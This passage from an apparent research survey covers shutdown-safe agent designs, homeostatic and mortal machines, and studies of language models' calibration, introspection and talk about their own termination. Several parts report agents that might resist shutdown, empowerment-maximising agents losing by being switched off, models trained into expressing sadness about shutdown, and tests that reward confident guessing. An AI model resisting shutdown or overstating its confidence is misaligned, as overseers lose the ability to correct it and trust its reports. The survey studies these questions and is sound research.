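| Proposal | What the agent must represent correctly | What must not affect its choices |
|---|---|---|
| Safe interruptibility | What its own policy would do without an override | The chance of an interruption |
| Utility indifference | The value of continuing at the moment of shutdown | The chance of shutdown |
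| Off-switch game | How reliable people's decisions are, and how unsure it is of its goal | Nothing |
| Aversion to interfering | Which actions would affect the button | What it could gain by taking them |
| No preference between lengths | How long the run might last, and how well each option would turn out in each case | Its ability to change the chance of each length |

The off-switch game requires the richest self-model. The robot must distinguish a shutdown by a caretaker who has seen a problem from a power cut, because only the caretaker's decision is evidence about the robot's goal. The robot also needs good calibration, since one that wrongly puts its chance of being right at 0.95 will stop deferring too early.

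The other proposals differ in what they require the agent to disregard about its shutdown. A compensated robot acts as if no shutdown will cut its work short, so it leaves the urgent parcel until last. A neutral robot disregards only its own influence on when shutdown happens. Delivering the urgent parcel first scores 9 if shutdown comes between the deliveries and 13 if it comes later. The other order scores 4 and 14. If the neutral robot gives both cases equal weight, it compares totals of 22 and 18 and delivers the urgent parcel first. An agent can therefore prepare for its shutdown without trying to change when it happens.

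A neutral robot may also need to distinguish shutdown from other kinds of termination. Suppose it has an 80% chance of running out of charge at noon with 20 points, and a 20% chance of lasting until six and earning 50. A detour to its dock would raise its chance of lasting until six to 80% but take 2 points off either total, so its expected score would rise from 26 to 42. But if its neutrality covers running out of charge, the robot will not make the detour, because doing so lowers its score whether it stops at noon or at six. To make it recharge, its designers would have to apply neutrality only to endings that people choose.

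## Machines that must maintain themselves to continue

A robot that is neutral about every kind of ending may let its battery run flat, so its designers have to give it a reason to recharge. Some researchers propose building the whole machine around such needs, by giving it an internal condition, such as its charge or temperature, that it has to keep within bounds to go on running. Supporters expect these machines to adapt better to new situations and perhaps to care about others. Critics worry that the machines would resist shutdown or suffer.

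### Reward as the reduction of a need

Animals keep their temperature, blood sugar and water within narrow limits, a process known as *homeostasis*. Designers of reinforcement learning agents usually choose the rewards by hand. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, instead calculate reward from the state of the agent's body. Their theory has four parts:

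1. The internal state H lists the variables the body regulates, h₁, h₂ and so on.
2. The set point H* gives the ideal value of each variable.
3. The drive D measures the distance between the two: D(H) = (Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m), where n and m are constants.
4. The reward for an outcome is the amount by which it reduces the drive. If the outcome changes the internal state by K, the reward is D(H) − D(H + K).

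Take an agent with one variable, energy, and a set point of 10. With n = 4 and m = 2, its drive is the square of its distance from the set point. It has 4 units of energy, and each portion of food adds 2:

1. The first portion raises its energy from 4 to 6. The drive falls from 36 to 16, so the reward is 20 points.
2. The second raises its energy from 6 to 8. The drive falls from 16 to 4, so the reward is 12 points.

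The same food is therefore worth more when the agent is more depleted. A third portion would earn 4 points, and a fourth would overshoot the set point and lose 4. This pattern requires n to be greater than m. If they were equal, the drive would be the distance, and every portion would earn 2 points until the agent was full.

Other needs also affect the value of food. If the agent is also 6 units short of water, its drive is √(6⁴ + 6⁴), or about 50.9. The first portion of food lowers this to 39.4, so it earns 11.5 points instead of 20. The formula also makes the agent cautious. At 4 units of energy with no water shortage, a guaranteed portion earns 20 points, while an even chance of two portions or none earns 16 on average.

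Keramati and Gutkin prove that an agent that maximises the discounted sum of these rewards also minimises the discounted sum of its deviations from the set point. The proof needs the discounting. Without it, an agent whose drive goes from 36 to 16 to 4 earns 32 points, and so does an agent whose drive climbs from 36 to 64 and then drops to 4, even though the second agent comes closer to starvation. With γ = 0.9, the first agent earns 30.8 points and the second only 26.

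An agent that looks ahead can also act before a need arises. Keramati and Gutkin simulate an experiment in which animals received a daily injection of alcohol, always after the same cue. The alcohol lowered their body temperature, but the drop faded over eight days. On the ninth day the animals received the cue without the alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal. Like the animals, the simulated agents learned to warm themselves at the cue.

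The theory suggests how an agent could learn to avoid death without dying, because even a small step away from the set point brings a penalty. In a simulation of 100,000 agents that started 30 units from their set point, none moved more than 61 units away from it in 1,500 steps. This protects the agent only from dangers that build up gradually. For example, a robot with a full battery can approach a cliff without its drive signalling any danger.

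An agent can have needs without having a self-model. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025) note in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* that most earlier studies used agents with no explicit model of how their internal state changes. Such an agent senses hunger and has learned how to respond, much like a delivery robot that heads for its dock at 20% charge. They also describe an intermediate kind of agent that has to learn about the world but knows how its own body works, so it could predict when it will next be hungry.

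Designers can combine a bodily need with an ordinary task. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) subtracts a penalty from the task reward when variables such as energy, heat or strain on the motors leave their preferred range, and a weight sets how much the machine's condition matters relative to the task. *Emotion-Inspired Learning Signals (EILS)* (2025) uses "homeostatic" more loosely, for an agent that has no body to maintain but regulates its own learning. The agent learns faster when its "stress" is too high.

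### The case for vulnerable machines

Man and Damasio (2019), in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, point out that defining intelligence as the ability to achieve goals leaves open whose goals they are. They argue that an intelligent agent in an unpredictable world should have self-preservation as a goal of its own. They hope that a process resembling homeostasis might let machines that draw on soft robotics "care about what they do or think".

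Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, extend this to caring about others. They count a state as terminal, in the sense that matters for mortality, only if the agent's world model contains no way to continue from it and no outside reset brings the agent back. They then define four terms:

- *Integrity* is the agent's ability to avoid terminal states with its present sensors, actuators (the parts that carry out its actions) and policy.
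- *Health* is the probability that it will keep its integrity over a given period.
- *Vulnerability* is the extent to which changes in its sensors, actuators or policy make a terminal state more likely.
- *Empowerment* is how much influence its actions have over future states, together with how well it can predict what it will observe as a result.

For example, if a worn wheel would cut the delivery robot's chance of getting through the winter from 95% to 80%, its health would fall from 0.95 to 0.80, and the difference of 0.15 is one measure of its vulnerability to wheel wear. Researchers usually measure the influence part of empowerment in bits. A robot whose four actions reliably take it to four different places has 2 bits. If a jammed motor leaves it only two possible results, it has 1 bit. A wrecked robot has 0 bits because nothing it does changes the outcome.

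Christov-Moore and colleagues argue as follows:

1. The agent is part of its environment, so events there can damage the parts it uses to sense, decide and act.
2. Unless it does something about this, it drifts towards terminal states.
3. To last, it must keep itself in working order and keep its future options open, which means increasing its empowerment.
4. This takes causal models of its own condition and of other agents, who can open or close its options. Such models should also carry over to new situations.
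5. If its future depends on others, protecting their ability to act protects its own. It may also come to treat reliable partners as part of itself, and so care for them.

The paper is an argument and reports no new experiments, but some earlier evidence supports the claim about adapting to change. In *Need is All You Need*, Man, Damasio and Neven (2022) built a neural network that classified handwritten digits. The digits it processed could raise or lower its learning rate. When the researchers changed which labels went with which images, this network adapted better than one without the feedback, and its advantage was largest when the changes came fastest. However, only the network's learning rate was at stake, and nothing in the design could end its run.

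### A talking agent whose health only declines

In *Synthetic Linguistic Agency*, Chen and Chen (2026) simulated an agent whose death is permanent within the simulation. It starts with 350 points of health, which never rises, and dies when its health reaches zero. In each encounter, a partner makes a request, either politely or in a businesslike way. The agent can refuse silently (no damage), refuse but appeal for protection (0.25 points of damage), answer and appeal (1.75), or answer and offer an exchange (1.75). Ageing does another 4 points of damage unless the partner protects the agent, and all damage grows as health falls, up to about double. At full health, answering is therefore better than silent refusal only if the chance of protection is above roughly 1.75/4, or 0.44.

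The agent has an accurate model of its own decline from the start, but it has to learn which partners will protect it and what to say to them first. It then favours the action that would give it the longest expected life if it stayed silent and unprotected afterwards.

Each agent first went through 60 encounters. For half of the agents used in the main tests, polite partners tended to protect an agent that answered and appealed, while businesslike partners responded better to an exchange. For the other half, the reverse was true. Chen and Chen then ran tests on two batches of 200 agents. Agents that used what they had learned about partners and phrasing lasted 1.4 encounters longer in one batch and 1.6 in the other than versions that ignored both, a gain of 5 to 6%.

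An agent's health also affected its choices slightly. The researchers compared an agent's choices with 50 encounters left and with one left. When they hid its current health from the part that weighs its options, the difference between the two sets of choices shrank by about 0.05, on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap.

In a control condition, the simulation restored the agent's health after every encounter. Choosing the right words still raised the chance of protection by about 30 percentage points, but it no longer affected health at the next encounter, because the restoration erased any difference. The control agents also pursued a different objective, 4 points for protection minus a penalty for the action, so any difference between their choices and those of the mortal agents could come from the objective instead of from mortality.

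Chen and Chen acknowledge that they tested one configuration in one scripted world, with four actions and no human participants. The body has one variable and a known rate of decline. They have not tested whether the results hold with recovery, uncertain sensing, a wrong body model or physical damage.

Some recent artificial agents can die. In DECIDE-SIM (2025), by Alireza Mohamadi and Ali Yavari, four agents built on language models lose power every turn and shut down permanently at zero, though they can transfer power to one another. In a 2025 simulation by Atsushi Masumori and Takashi Ikegami, agents use up energy by acting and die when they run out. "aRtificiaL death" (2023), by Marcin Korecki, Cesare Carissimo and Tanner Lund, comes from artificial life, the field that studies lifelike behaviour in artificial systems. Its agents die irreversibly, but new agents inherit "stories", records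 of what happened to earlier ones.

### Whether shared vulnerability leads to care

Two robots that need to recharge might help each other, but they might also fight if there is only one dock. Christov-Moore and colleagues argue that restricting others often backfires in the long run, because cooperating agents can reach more possible futures than isolated or hostile ones. They limit this claim to agents that depend on each other enough. An agent that helps others only to keep its own options open may stop helping a partner that is no longer useful to it.

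Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, tested whether homeostatic agents share food. One agent, the Possessor, could eat or pass food to a Partner that had no other source. Each agent's energy was either high or low, and high energy had a 10% chance of dropping at each step. The run ended if either agent stayed low for ten steps in a row. The researchers compared four versions of the Possessor, with 20 runs of each:

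| What the Possessor had | Did it learn to keep both fed? |
|---|---|
| Only its own need | No |
| A view of the Partner's energy | No |
| A drive that included the Partner's | Yes, often passing food when the Partner did not need it |
| Both the view and the shared drive | Yes, passing food more selectively |

The shared drive was D = D(Possessor) + 0.5 × D(Partner). With the squared drive from the food example, eating a portion is worth 4 points to a Possessor 2 units below its set point. Giving it to a Partner 6 units below is worth 0.5 × 20 = 10 points, so the Possessor shares. If both are 6 units below, eating is worth 20 points and sharing 10, so the Possessor eats.

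In these experiments, care came from a term that the designers added, not from vulnerability or from seeing the Partner's need. Designers could add the same term to a machine with no needs of its own. Christov-Moore and colleagues also cite an agent that, without an explicit goal of helping, gave up some of its own freedom of action so that a "pet" could move around more. But this happened when the agent's representation included the pet's states, which was also the designers' choice.

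However, the food-sharing result doesn't refute the argument from vulnerability. The Partner's collapse ended the run for both agents, but the Possessor had little incentive to prevent this, because an agent that stays near its set point earns about zero reward per step, and the end of a run normally counts as zero too. A fairer test would use a Possessor that gains from a longer run.

Yoshida and Man found that having similar needs can help one agent understand another's. In a later test, the Possessor saw only five numbers representing the Partner's emotional expression. Both agents turned energy into expressions in the same way, so the Possessor could learn to read its own expressions and apply this to the Partner's. In a version where the Possessor had to carry the food along a corridor, pairs lasted 2,812 steps on average when it learned this skill and also shared the Partner's drive.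 Without the training, they lasted 1,182. When the Possessor could read the Partner but did not share its drive, they lasted 342 steps, about as long as an agent that starts at its set point can go without food.

### A need to persist and the off switch

Christov-Moore and colleagues concede that an agent motivated to persist might resist shutdown or correction. They argue that a powerful agent with no stake in the world may be more dangerous, and that a vulnerable one may accept correction more readily because it shares priorities with people. They offer no experimental evidence for either claim, and a shared wish to survive doesn't obviously make an agent willing to be shut down.

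The strength of the conflict depends on the kind of need. Under Keramati and Gutkin's formula, an agent's total future reward cannot exceed its current drive. A robot with a drive of 36 can gain at most 36 points by continuing, and a fully charged one can gain nothing. If shutdown counts as zero, the fully charged robot won't give up any reward to prevent it. Designers would lose this advantage if they scored shutdown like an empty battery or added a reward for deliveries.

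Empowerment has no such ceiling. Shutdown reduces it to 0 bits, so a robot that maximises empowerment loses by being shut down even when its battery is full. Chen and Chen's agent would also lose, because it values its remaining life. But the simulation has no off switch, so nobody has tested whether the agent would interfere with one.

### Copies and backups

*Mortal Machines* (2025) is a short workshop paper on what mortality means for processes that people can copy, pause, reset or erase. If the delivery robot's owner saves its program and memory every night and has a spare body ready, a crash at five in the afternoon destroys one body and that day's learning. The robot continues the next morning, unless we regard the restored robot as a different individual.

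An agent's death is permanent under the rules of Chen and Chen's simulation. But the researchers saved a snapshot of each adult agent and started several continuations from it, so one continuation could die while another carried on.

Christov-Moore and colleagues reply that death is relative to the agent. Outsiders may be able to restore its parts, but from the agent's perspective, its capacity to act or recover has fallen to zero. This argument holds for a robot that knows nothing of its backups. Once it learns about them, its world model includes a way to continue, and it no longer meets their definition of a mortal agent.

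A machine would be harder to restore if what it had learned depended on its particular hardware. Alexander Ororbia and Karl Friston develop a related idea, *mortal computation*, which ties an agent's persistence to the physical material that runs it. Chen and Chen suggest attaching their agent to a low-risk physical body that suffers some irreversible damage. Even then, the owner could copy the program unless the damage also affected the parts that store it.

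### The risk of suffering

Man and Damasio want to build machines with equivalents of feeling. Christov-Moore and colleagues link changes in an agent's predicted integrity to positive and negative feeling, and describe stress as based on a threat the agent cannot immediately resolve. If such projects succeeded, a machine failing to maintain itself might suffer.

In "Artificial Suffering" (2021), Metzinger called for a global moratorium until 2050 on research that directly aims to create artificial consciousness or knowingly risks doing so. On his account, suffering requires consciousness, a conscious self-model, negative states that belong to that self, and transparency, which prevents the system from recognising those states as representations. Copying adds to the danger because, if one saved agent can suffer, each running copy presumably can too.

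One reply is that a machine can have a need without feeling it, just as it can have a self-model without being conscious. Few people would say that a program with a drive of 36 is hungry. This is reassuring about the simple agents in these experiments, but less so about machines that researchers hope will feel. Man and Damasio see their machines partly as a way to investigate consciousness, and without an agreed test for it, they might not know when they had succeeded. A designer who only wants a robot to recharge in time can avoid most of the risk by adding a penalty for low charge and leaving feelings out of the design.

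### Being mortal and representing mortality

An agent can be mortal without representing its mortality. Suppose the delivery robot can earn 10 points by crossing a narrow footbridge, with a 5% chance of falling into the canal and being destroyed. The rest of its working life is worth 400 points. If it considers only the delivery, it values the trip at 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 points and sets off. If it also counts the 5% chance of losing those 400 points, the trip is worth 9.5 − 20 = −10.5. Chen and Chen created a similar case when they prevented their agent from using its health to make choices. Its body could still wear out and die, but it weighed its options as if it always had 50 encounters left.

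The reverse can also happen. A second robot wrongly represents a fall as final, so it does not cross. Its owner has a backup and a spare body, so a fall would lose only 20 points of work. The robot therefore misses a trip worth 9.5 − 1 = 8.5 points.

Christov-Moore and colleagues require both conditions, since their terminal states allow no continuation in the agent's world model and no rescue from outside. But only what the agent represents can make it cautious about the bridge. Being mortal helps only if it leads the agent to represent such a state in time, perhaps from warning signs such as falling charge or from records like the inherited stories in "aRtificiaL death".

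## What language models represent about themselves

A language model learns to predict the next word in text written mostly by people, who describe what they remember, what they find difficult and how they feel about dying. It can therefore produce fluent statements about its own knowledge, limits and termination without representing any of them. Developers then train it further, partly to talk about itself in ways they have chosen, which makes its statements even harder to interpret.

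### Four ways to check a statement

Suppose a language model states that it will probably fail at a certain programming job. Researchers can check in four ways whether a self-model lies behind the statement:

1. Accuracy. Does the statement fit the facts about this very system? "Language models make mistakes in arithmetic" may be true of most models and false of this one.
2. Advantage. Does the model predict itself better than an outsider with the same evidence could?
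3. Cause. If researchers change the internal state that the statement is supposed to describe, does the statement change too?
4. Use. Does the model act on the statement, for instance by declining the job or asking for help?

Philosophers use the term *privileged access* for self-knowledge that gives a person an advantage over observers. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which people can notice in themselves without watching their own behaviour. Researchers disagree about which outsider a language model should have to beat to show privileged access. According to *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), some compare the model with one particular rival, while Song and colleagues require it to beat any method an outsider could run with equal or less computation.

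A self-model can be useful even if it predicts the system's behavior no better than an outside observer could. A delivery robot plans better with a log of its trips up a ramp, even though anyone who downloaded the log could predict its success equally well. Comparing a model's predictions about itself with an outside observer's matters when asking whether the model's reports draw on its internal states or on general knowledge about AI systems.

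### Why training can reward guessing

In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues found that larger language models were reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, according to *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026). But models still produce confident falsehoods, known as *hallucinations*. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates.

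Kalai and colleagues trace language models' factual errors to two stages of training. In the first, a model learns to imitate a large body of text. They prove that its error rate will be at least about twice the rate at which the same model, used as a classifier, would misjudge whether a statement is valid. Birthdays don't follow patterns that a model can learn, as spelling does, so a model that hasn't seen a person's birthday has about a 1 in 365 chance of guessing it. The share of birthdays that appear exactly once in the training text gives an estimate of the share missing from it. If 20% appear exactly once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong at this stage.

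Later training could teach the model to answer "I don't know", but the usual tests discourage this. Most give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so a guess with a 1 in 365 chance of being right has a higher expected score than not answering. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know".

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence target t in the instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. Answering then raises a model's expected score only if its chance of being right is above t. Suppose two models both know the answers to 70 of 100 questions and have a 20% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. One always guesses and the other admits when it doesn't know. Under ordinary grading, the guesser averages 76 points and the honest model gets 70. With a target of 75%,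 each mistake loses 3 points, so the guesser's average drops to 70 + 6 − 72 = 4, while the honest model still gets 70.

The argument shows what the tests reward, but not how much they contribute to current models' overconfidence. Developers also train models on people's ratings, and raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them. Changing how the tests are scored would reward a model for knowing when it is likely to be wrong, but the model would still have to learn to recognize this.

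OpenAI's summary *Why language models hallucinate* argues that hallucinations are not inevitable because a model can abstain. Xu and colleagues argued in 2024 that no language model can avoid hallucination on every input. The two claims are compatible because Xu and colleagues count any departure from the correct output as a hallucination, which would normally include "I don't know".

### Stated confidence in 2026

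*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, May 2026) argues that grading models on accuracy encourages them to hallucinate, and reports that the problem persists in the most advanced models. Measurements from the same year show large differences between models.

*ConfidenceBench* (2026) asks models for their confidence on a private set of multiple-choice questions. It uses the Brier score, which is based on the squared difference between stated probabilities and the correct answers, so lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 0.103, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite the worst, 0.367. Two models did better than the human tester. Larger models and those that reasoned for longer were generally better calibrated, but newer models were not always better than older ones. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four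 types of question.

The Brier score also improves with a model's knowledge of the subject. For yes-or-no forecasts, a perfectly calibrated model scores about 0.05 if it is always 95% confident and 0.24 if it is always 60% confident. Some of the gap between Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite may therefore come from differences in subject knowledge.

Models are worse at judging their own accuracy when they have to find evidence themselves. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), models from six developers routinely reported 90% to 100% confidence but were right far less often. GPT-5.6 Sol put almost all its answers in that range, while Claude Fable 5's confidence varied more. No model declined to answer, but the scoring gave them no reason to.

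Confidence of this kind passes the accuracy test for some models on some questions. It would pass the test of use if a model regularly declined questions when its confidence was low.

### Forecasting success at a task

Knowing a fact differs from being able to complete a task, so researchers have also asked models to predict their own success. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) found that every model tested was overconfident, though most were better than chance at telling which tasks they were more likely to complete. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this, except among Claude models. Several leading models became more overconfident as they progressed through tasks with many steps.

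In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked agents to estimate their chance of success before, during and after a task. Some agents predicted a 77% success rate but succeeded 22% of the time. Estimates made before starting tended to separate successes from failures better than estimates made after reviewing the finished work, though the difference was not always significant. Asking the agent to look for bugs in the work gave the best calibration.

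Some models overestimate their chance of success more than others. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models read descriptions of command-line tasks and estimated their chance of completing each one. On the easier of two task sets, the average forecast exceeded the success rate by 13 percentage points for GLM-5.2, 22 for Tmax-9B and 38 for Qwen3.5-9B. On the harder set, the gaps were 15, 24 and 41 points. All the models lowered their forecasts for the harder tasks, but by less than their success rates fell.

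In the most demanding test, *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 unsolved problems in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics. The model chose problems it gave itself at least an even chance of settling in one or two sessions. It estimated its probability of settling each one, then worked on them for almost three weeks. The researchers excluded 13 problems because someone had already solved them or the statement was defective. The model settled 9 of the remaining 87, or 10.3%, compared with an average forecast of 61.7%.

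| Forecast | Problems | Average forecast | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 |
| 90% or more | 1 | 90% | 0 |

The model's forecasts had a Brier score of 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by always answering 50%. But it tended to give higher forecasts to the problems it solved. A randomly chosen solved problem had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen unsolved one about 71% of the time. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems with forecasts of at least 75%, and 5 of the other 70. A mathematician with limited computing time would therefore do better to start with the problems with the highest forecasts than to pick at random.

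The way the researchers obtained the problems may explain some of the overconfidence. If a model's estimates are sometimes too high and sometimes too low, a list of problems it rates above 50% will contain many that it has overrated. The nine successes also include two closely linked problems and another three solved by one method, so fewer than nine were independent. But the model had far more time than the one or two sessions its forecasts assumed, which makes its low success rate more striking. Nobody asked mathematicians to forecast the same outcomes, so the study doesn't show whether the model could forecast them any better than an outsider.

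Barkan and colleagues found that the models acted on these forecasts, making decisions that were approximately rational given their own estimates. Suppose a job earns 10 points if an agent succeeds and loses 10 if it fails. An agent that puts its chance of success at 77% expects to gain 5.4 points, so it accepts. But if its real chance is 22%, the expected result is a loss of 5.6 points, and the agent has reasoned correctly from a wrong estimate. After failing at earlier tasks in the same conversation, some models lowered their estimates and made significantly better decisions, while others stayed overconfident.

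### Time, budgets and context

An agent also needs to know what resources a task will take. In *AgentTime* (2026), three agents estimated how long they would need for each of 222 tasks, then did the tasks in separate runs without a time limit. The median estimate was 15 minutes for all three, but the median time taken was 13 minutes for Claude Fable 5.1, 10 for GPT-6 Astra and 6 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents overestimated how long their own work would take, whereas people usually underestimate it.

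The identical medians suggest that the agents were estimating how long such tasks usually take, not how fast they work. But forecasts with the same median can still vary a lot, and one of GPT-6 Astra's was 80 hours. Having each agent forecast the others' times as well would test self-knowledge better. If Claude Fable 5.1 predicted GPT-5.6 Sol's times as well as Sol did, Sol's forecasts would show no advantage from self-knowledge.

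In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked agents to estimate upper and lower bounds on their remaining budget at every step, and to raise an alert if they were unlikely to finish. Across five leading agents and four environments, the correlation between skill at the tasks and skill at estimating budgets was only about 0.35. Lin and colleagues also report that agents can learn to make better estimates and can act on them.

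A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its *context window*. When an agent's record of its actions exceeds that limit, the surrounding software has to shorten or remove some of the record. Designers can tell the agent how much room is left. In *LLM Agents Are Latent Context Managers* (2026), the agent sees a dashboard that lists each block of text, its approximate length and the remaining budget. If the record would exceed the limit, the software disables the agent's ordinary tools until the agent has made room. *ContextBudget* (2026) trains a search agent under tighter and tighter limits and rewards only runs that stay within them.

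The figure on a dashboard is accurate because software outside the language model counts the text. Like the robot's battery gauge, it describes only the present. To decide whether to open another long document, the agent must also predict how much of its context window the document will fill and how much the rest of the job will need. The agent can use the dashboard figure, but only these predictions would amount to a self-model.

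### Whether models predict themselves better than others can

In 2025, Felix Binder and colleagues fine-tuned a language model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations. They then trained a second model on records of the first model's behaviour to make the same predictions. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the first model was more accurate, which suggests that it had information about itself that its past behaviour did not reveal. Other researchers found that models trained to explain their own internal computations did better than other models trained to explain those same computations. But *Masked by Consensus* (2026) notes that the advantage in self-prediction often appears only in simple settings and doesn't consistently carry over to unfamiliar tasks.

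Song and colleagues found no such advantage when they compared a model's judgements of whether sentences are grammatical with the probabilities it assigns to them. The judgements matched the model's own probabilities no better than they matched those of similar models. According to *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026), the similarity between models largely explained what had looked like self-knowledge.

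After writing a passage, a model can sometimes tell whether its *temperature*, a setting that controls how randomly it chooses words, was high or low. Song and colleagues found that another model could infer this equally well from the same prompt and passage. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) adds that models predicted their own temperature no better than that of other models. Such reports pass the accuracy test, but the evidence for them is in text that any reader could use.

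A further experiment made the answers harder to guess from general knowledge. Researchers trained models to make choices using randomly selected preferences, then asked them in a separate conversation how much weight they gave each consideration. *Can LLMs Introspect?* reports that untrained models could not guess the weights, with correlations of only 0.10 and −0.01 between their answers and the true values. The trained models also had no record of their choices to consult. They might still have learned the weights as a fact about themselves, without observing their decisions as they made them. That would count against introspection, but a stored fact can be part of a self-model, like the delivery robot's number for wheel drift.

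### Changing a state and checking the report

Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, introduced a more direct test in 2025 called *concept injection*. Researchers find the pattern of internal activity that corresponds to a concept, such as text in capital letters. They add this pattern to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation and ask the model whether it notices an injected "thought". They also run control trials in which they add nothing, to check whether the model claims to notice one anyway.

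*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes noticed when a concept had been injected into its activations and named the concept, and that some other models did so less often. Opus 4.1 reported the injection before the concept had affected its written answer, so it could not have inferred the injection from its own words. The report therefore meets the requirement that a self-report be caused by the state it describes. However, only the detection and the name of the concept have been checked, and the rest of what the model wrote about the experience may be invented.

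A model's denial can be misleading too. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into the earlier context of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model normally denied noticing anything, but its intermediate layers contained clear signs of detection, which faded in the final layers. When the researchers added a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, the detection rate rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6%.

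With the same document, the model's answers carried 1.05 bits of information about which of nine concepts the researchers had used, up from 0.61. Perfect identification would require about 3.2 bits, so the model did better than chance at naming the concept but was still often wrong. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) is more sceptical of this ability, arguing that a model may register that something is unusual without having reliable access to what it is.

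An injected pattern is also an artificial disturbance, so a model might detect it without being able to report its ordinary states. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) offers some evidence that the two abilities overlap. In a model trained to report simple internal signals, components involved in detecting injected signals also helped to report the model's own. The transfer was moderate, and the results leave open whether an untrained model has privileged access. The researchers suggest testing this by training a different model to predict the first one's answers. None of these experiments tests whether a model uses information about its state, because the model only has to answer a question about that state and makes no decision that depends on it.

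### Statements about ending

Language models can easily produce statements about their own ending, but these statements are hard to check. In *When AI Says It Feels*, Ishikawa, Ikeda and Ohba (2026) trained five small models to answer questions about themselves in opposite ways. They wrote 100 questions, including "Do you fear death?", and used 90 for training. They rewarded one version of each model for expressing feelings, intentions and a wish to continue, and reversed the sign of the reward for the other. They trained each version of each model from five random starting points, for a total of 50 runs.

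Researchers asked two versions of Qwen3-4B whether the eventual end of their existence made them anxious. One said it did, explaining that awareness of mortality is "a fundamental part of being human". The other said it had no consciousness or emotions and was not anxious. Both had started from the same model and the same random values, and neither was trained on new information about when or how it would stop running, so their opposite answers can't be evidence of different knowledge about their endings.

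The researchers published only this one pair as an illustration, and their evaluation set had ten questions. The five original models were all small, and they also judged the answers during training. Ishikawa and colleagues describe similar work on larger models by James Chua and others. In that work, models trained to claim consciousness began to express sadness about shutdown and a wish for lasting memory, although the training text mentioned neither. The effect was largest in GPT-4.1. A model's statements about shutdown can therefore change as a side effect of training on another subject.

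A prompt can have a similar influence. Dube, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, in *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* They collected 361,605 posts and 2.8 million comments from 47,379 agents over 23 days. Among about 210 longer posts that a classifier had labelled as fearful, existential anxiety was the largest category, at 19.5%, and 6.2% concerned a concrete technical risk.

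Most of the agents ran on software called OpenClaw, which places files about the agent's identity near the start of every prompt. One file includes the line "Each session you wake up fresh; these files are your memory." Others give the agent a name and an imagined life story. In a typical agent that the researchers inspected, the fixed part of the prompt, which includes these files, instructions and tool descriptions, took up about 25,300 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with about 200 for a typical post from another agent. Dube and colleagues conclude that the agents' existential talk comes largely from the premises in these files, which the model develops using what it has learned from human writing about death and memory loss.

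Some of this talk is accurate. One agent complained that its memory "dies every session unless I beg the filesystem to remember", which is how the software works. But the prompt included that fact, so any model given the same file could have written the complaint. The evidence that the files cause the talk is also indirect, because it comes from Dube and colleagues' inspection of the software. A firmer test would be to remove the lines about memory from some agents' files and compare their posts. Much of the material comes from a few very active accounts, as 1% of agents wrote 76% of all posts and comments.

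Mao (2026), in *Existential Indifference*, compared how Claude Opus 4.7 wrote about replacement and about permanent termination. Mao first asked the model for 100 descriptions of its existence a year ahead, including its hopes and goals. Many assumed a newer model would have taken its place. One read, "in a year I expect I won't be the default model anywhere". Mao then asked for another 100, this time telling the model that it would cease to exist in a year, with no successor. A program scored the texts from 0 to 1 for language about the future. The average was 0.331 for the first set and 0.076 for the second, and 52 texts in the second set scored zero.

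Mao takes the calm tone of the second set as a sign that the model's acceptance of its ending does not depend on having a successor. The scores don't establish this, because the second prompt rules out any future beyond a year and asks about the time remaining, so almost any writer would write less about the future in reply. The program also searched for fixed phrases of self-protection and found none in any of the Claude texts, which may only mean that its list was too narrow. Mao acknowledges that the replies might repeat what the model learned in training, and that a system could express calm while still preferring to continue.

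A model's expectation that it will be replaced is plausible, since developers regularly release new models, but an outsider who follows the industry could make the same prediction. None of these studies tested whether changing a model's internal state would change its statements about its own ending, and none gave the model a decision in which that ending mattered.

### Acting to avoid death in a simulation

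In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025), eight language models made decisions for characters in a simulation on a 30-by-30 grid. In one experiment, the agent's instructions were to go north and collect a treasure within 20 steps. The dangerous version added a warning that the agent had to cross a poison area and would soon die if it stepped on the poison. The prompt did not include an instruction to survive.

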